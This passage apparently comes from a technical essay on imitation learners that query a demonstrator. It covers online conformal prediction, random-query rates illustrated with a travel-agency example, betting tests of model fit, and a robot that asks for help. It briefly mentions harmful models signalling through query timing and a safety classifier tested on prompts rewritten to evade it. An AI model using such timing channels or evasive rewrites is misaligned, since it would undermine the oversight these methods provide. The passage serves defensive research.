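This learner sees the true label only when it predicts instead of abstaining. An imitator that queries has the reverse problem, since it sees the demonstrator's choice only when it doesn't act. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the learner sees the label only if its prediction set contains that label. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) allows for missing answers and combines long-run coverage with a regret bound, but its feedback still evaluates predictions the learner has made.

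Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study the imitator's arrangement directly. At each step, their learner either outputs a prediction set or queries the correct label. It queries at random at a fixed rate, and after each query it calculates how well every candidate threshold would have done. It then favours the thresholds with the best estimated record. If the rate is T^(−1/3) and there are M candidates, the expected share of steps with a correct prediction set is at least

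β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where the designers choose β. Over a million steps with six candidates, the learner queries 1% of the time, and the guarantee is 3.7 percentage points below β. It holds for any classifier and any sequence fixed in advance. Situations that depend on the learner's own actions, such as those a car gets itself into, fall outside this result.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts prompts for a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was 79% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59% accurate on prompts rewritten to evade it. Using about 5% of the labels, the method produced prediction sets only somewhat larger than those of a standard conformal method that used every label, with similar coverage. The researchers also prove that adapting the query rate to past answers or to the current input can't improve the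 worst case, because difficult inputs may come when the learner rarely queries. Adapting the rate can still help when the data have an exploitable pattern.

### Random checks after the trigger falls silent

Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator stops learning once a single model remains in its top set. With a fixed chance of a random query, it keeps receiving answers from the demonstrator. Cohen suggested adding a one-in-a-million chance at every step, though he meant this to make it harder for harmful models to send signals through query timing.

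Suppose the designers of the travel agency's imitator compare the agent's answers on guest nights with the surviving model, which predicts yes two thirds of the time. Five refusals in a row have a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, under that model. The table gives the average number of decisions needed to collect these five answers and how many times the imitator recommends the dangerous food in the meantime.

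| Chance of a random query | Decisions until a guest night is checked | Decisions until five are checked | Dangerous recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50,000 | 330 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 500,000 | 3,330 |
| One in a million | 100 million | 500 million | 3.3 million |

If the designers suspected that the guest mattered, they could query on every guest night. They would still query on 1% of decisions, but after 500 decisions they would have five refusals and no dangerous recommendations. Random checks are slow because they don't depend on anyone knowing where to look.

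Random checks reveal a change much faster when it affects the agent's behaviour on every night. Suppose the client marries the guest, so that the agent always refuses. With a 1% query rate, five checks take about 500 decisions. But the designers should compare these answers with the model separately as well as adding them to the posterior, because the accumulated answers make the posterior slower to respond to a change. After 100,000 decisions with random checks, about 1,000 extra answers have raised the 2/3 model's lead from 47 to about 367. It would then take 321 refusals, or about 32,000 decisions, to bring the 1/3 model back into the top set.

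### Testing whether any model fits

A posterior only compares models with one another, so a test of fit has to compare each model with the answers. One way is to bet against the model. The stake starts at 1, and each check on a guest night multiplies it by 2.7 if the agent refuses and by 0.15 if she says yes. Each factor is the bettor's probability for that answer divided by the model's, where the bettor thinks she refuses 90% of the time and the model predicts refusal a third of the time. If the model is right, the stake stays the same on average, because 2.7/3 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 1. By the share-price argument behind Theorem 2, it then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Five refusals in a row bring it to 143.

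The designers can safely look at the stake after every answer. Watching for five refusals in a row would eventually raise a false alarm, because such a run would turn up about once every 360 checks even if the model were right. The bet works best if the agent refuses about 90% of the time, but the limit on false alarms holds even if that guess is wrong.

To conclude that no model in the class fits, the designers have to reject each one. The 1/3 model predicts refusal two thirds of the time, so five refusals are only weak evidence against it. It takes 14 refusals in a row to bring their probability under that model below 0.4%, and observing that many takes about 140,000 decisions at a 1% query rate.

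Someone also has to group the answers by whether the guest was there. If the request lists 100 details, the designers could test the answers for each one, but there is about a one in three chance that some harmless detail would show five refusals by luck. Requiring seven refusals per detail reduces that chance to about 5%. Even with a million candidate groups, 16 refusals per group would be enough, though groups that specific may come up too rarely to provide them. The number of answers needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups, so a broad search is practical when each detail is fairly common.

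If the request doesn't mention the guest, no test of the agent's answers can reveal the fault, because a model with a 66% chance of yes would pass every such test. To find it, the designers would have to look at what happened after the imitator's own recommendations, for example by counting allergic reactions.

### What to do when the test fails

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) have a robot respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. The robot samples several plans from its policy and predicts the outcome of each. A model that handles both images and text then picks the plan that matches the user's instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities into a set of options. If the set contains one plan, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what she meant. If it contains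 only "none of the above", a person takes over, and the robot uses her actions to train a correction to its policy. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model.

The extra option lets the robot ask for help when all its plans agree, which a disagreement trigger can't do. But the model that evaluates the plans has to identify them all as bad. Without information about the allergy, it could approve a plan to serve the dangerous food, and the guarantee would still hold if this happened in few enough scenarios.

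In Variant B, retraining on the new answers doesn't help if the models still ignore the guest. When they retrain, Zhao and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the expert. The designers can instead hand all guest nights, which make up 1% of decisions, back to the agent. They can also add a model that takes the guest into account, which would enter the top set after very little evidence.

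A failed test of the overall rate is harder to act on, since it doesn't identify which decisions are wrong. Variant A and the case where the guest comes on 10% of nights have the same overall rate, so both would fail after about 200 answers. The cautious response would be to query on every decision until someone finds the cause. Finding it may not take long if the request mentions the guest, because about 20 of the 200 answers would come from nights when he was there, and all of those would be refusals.
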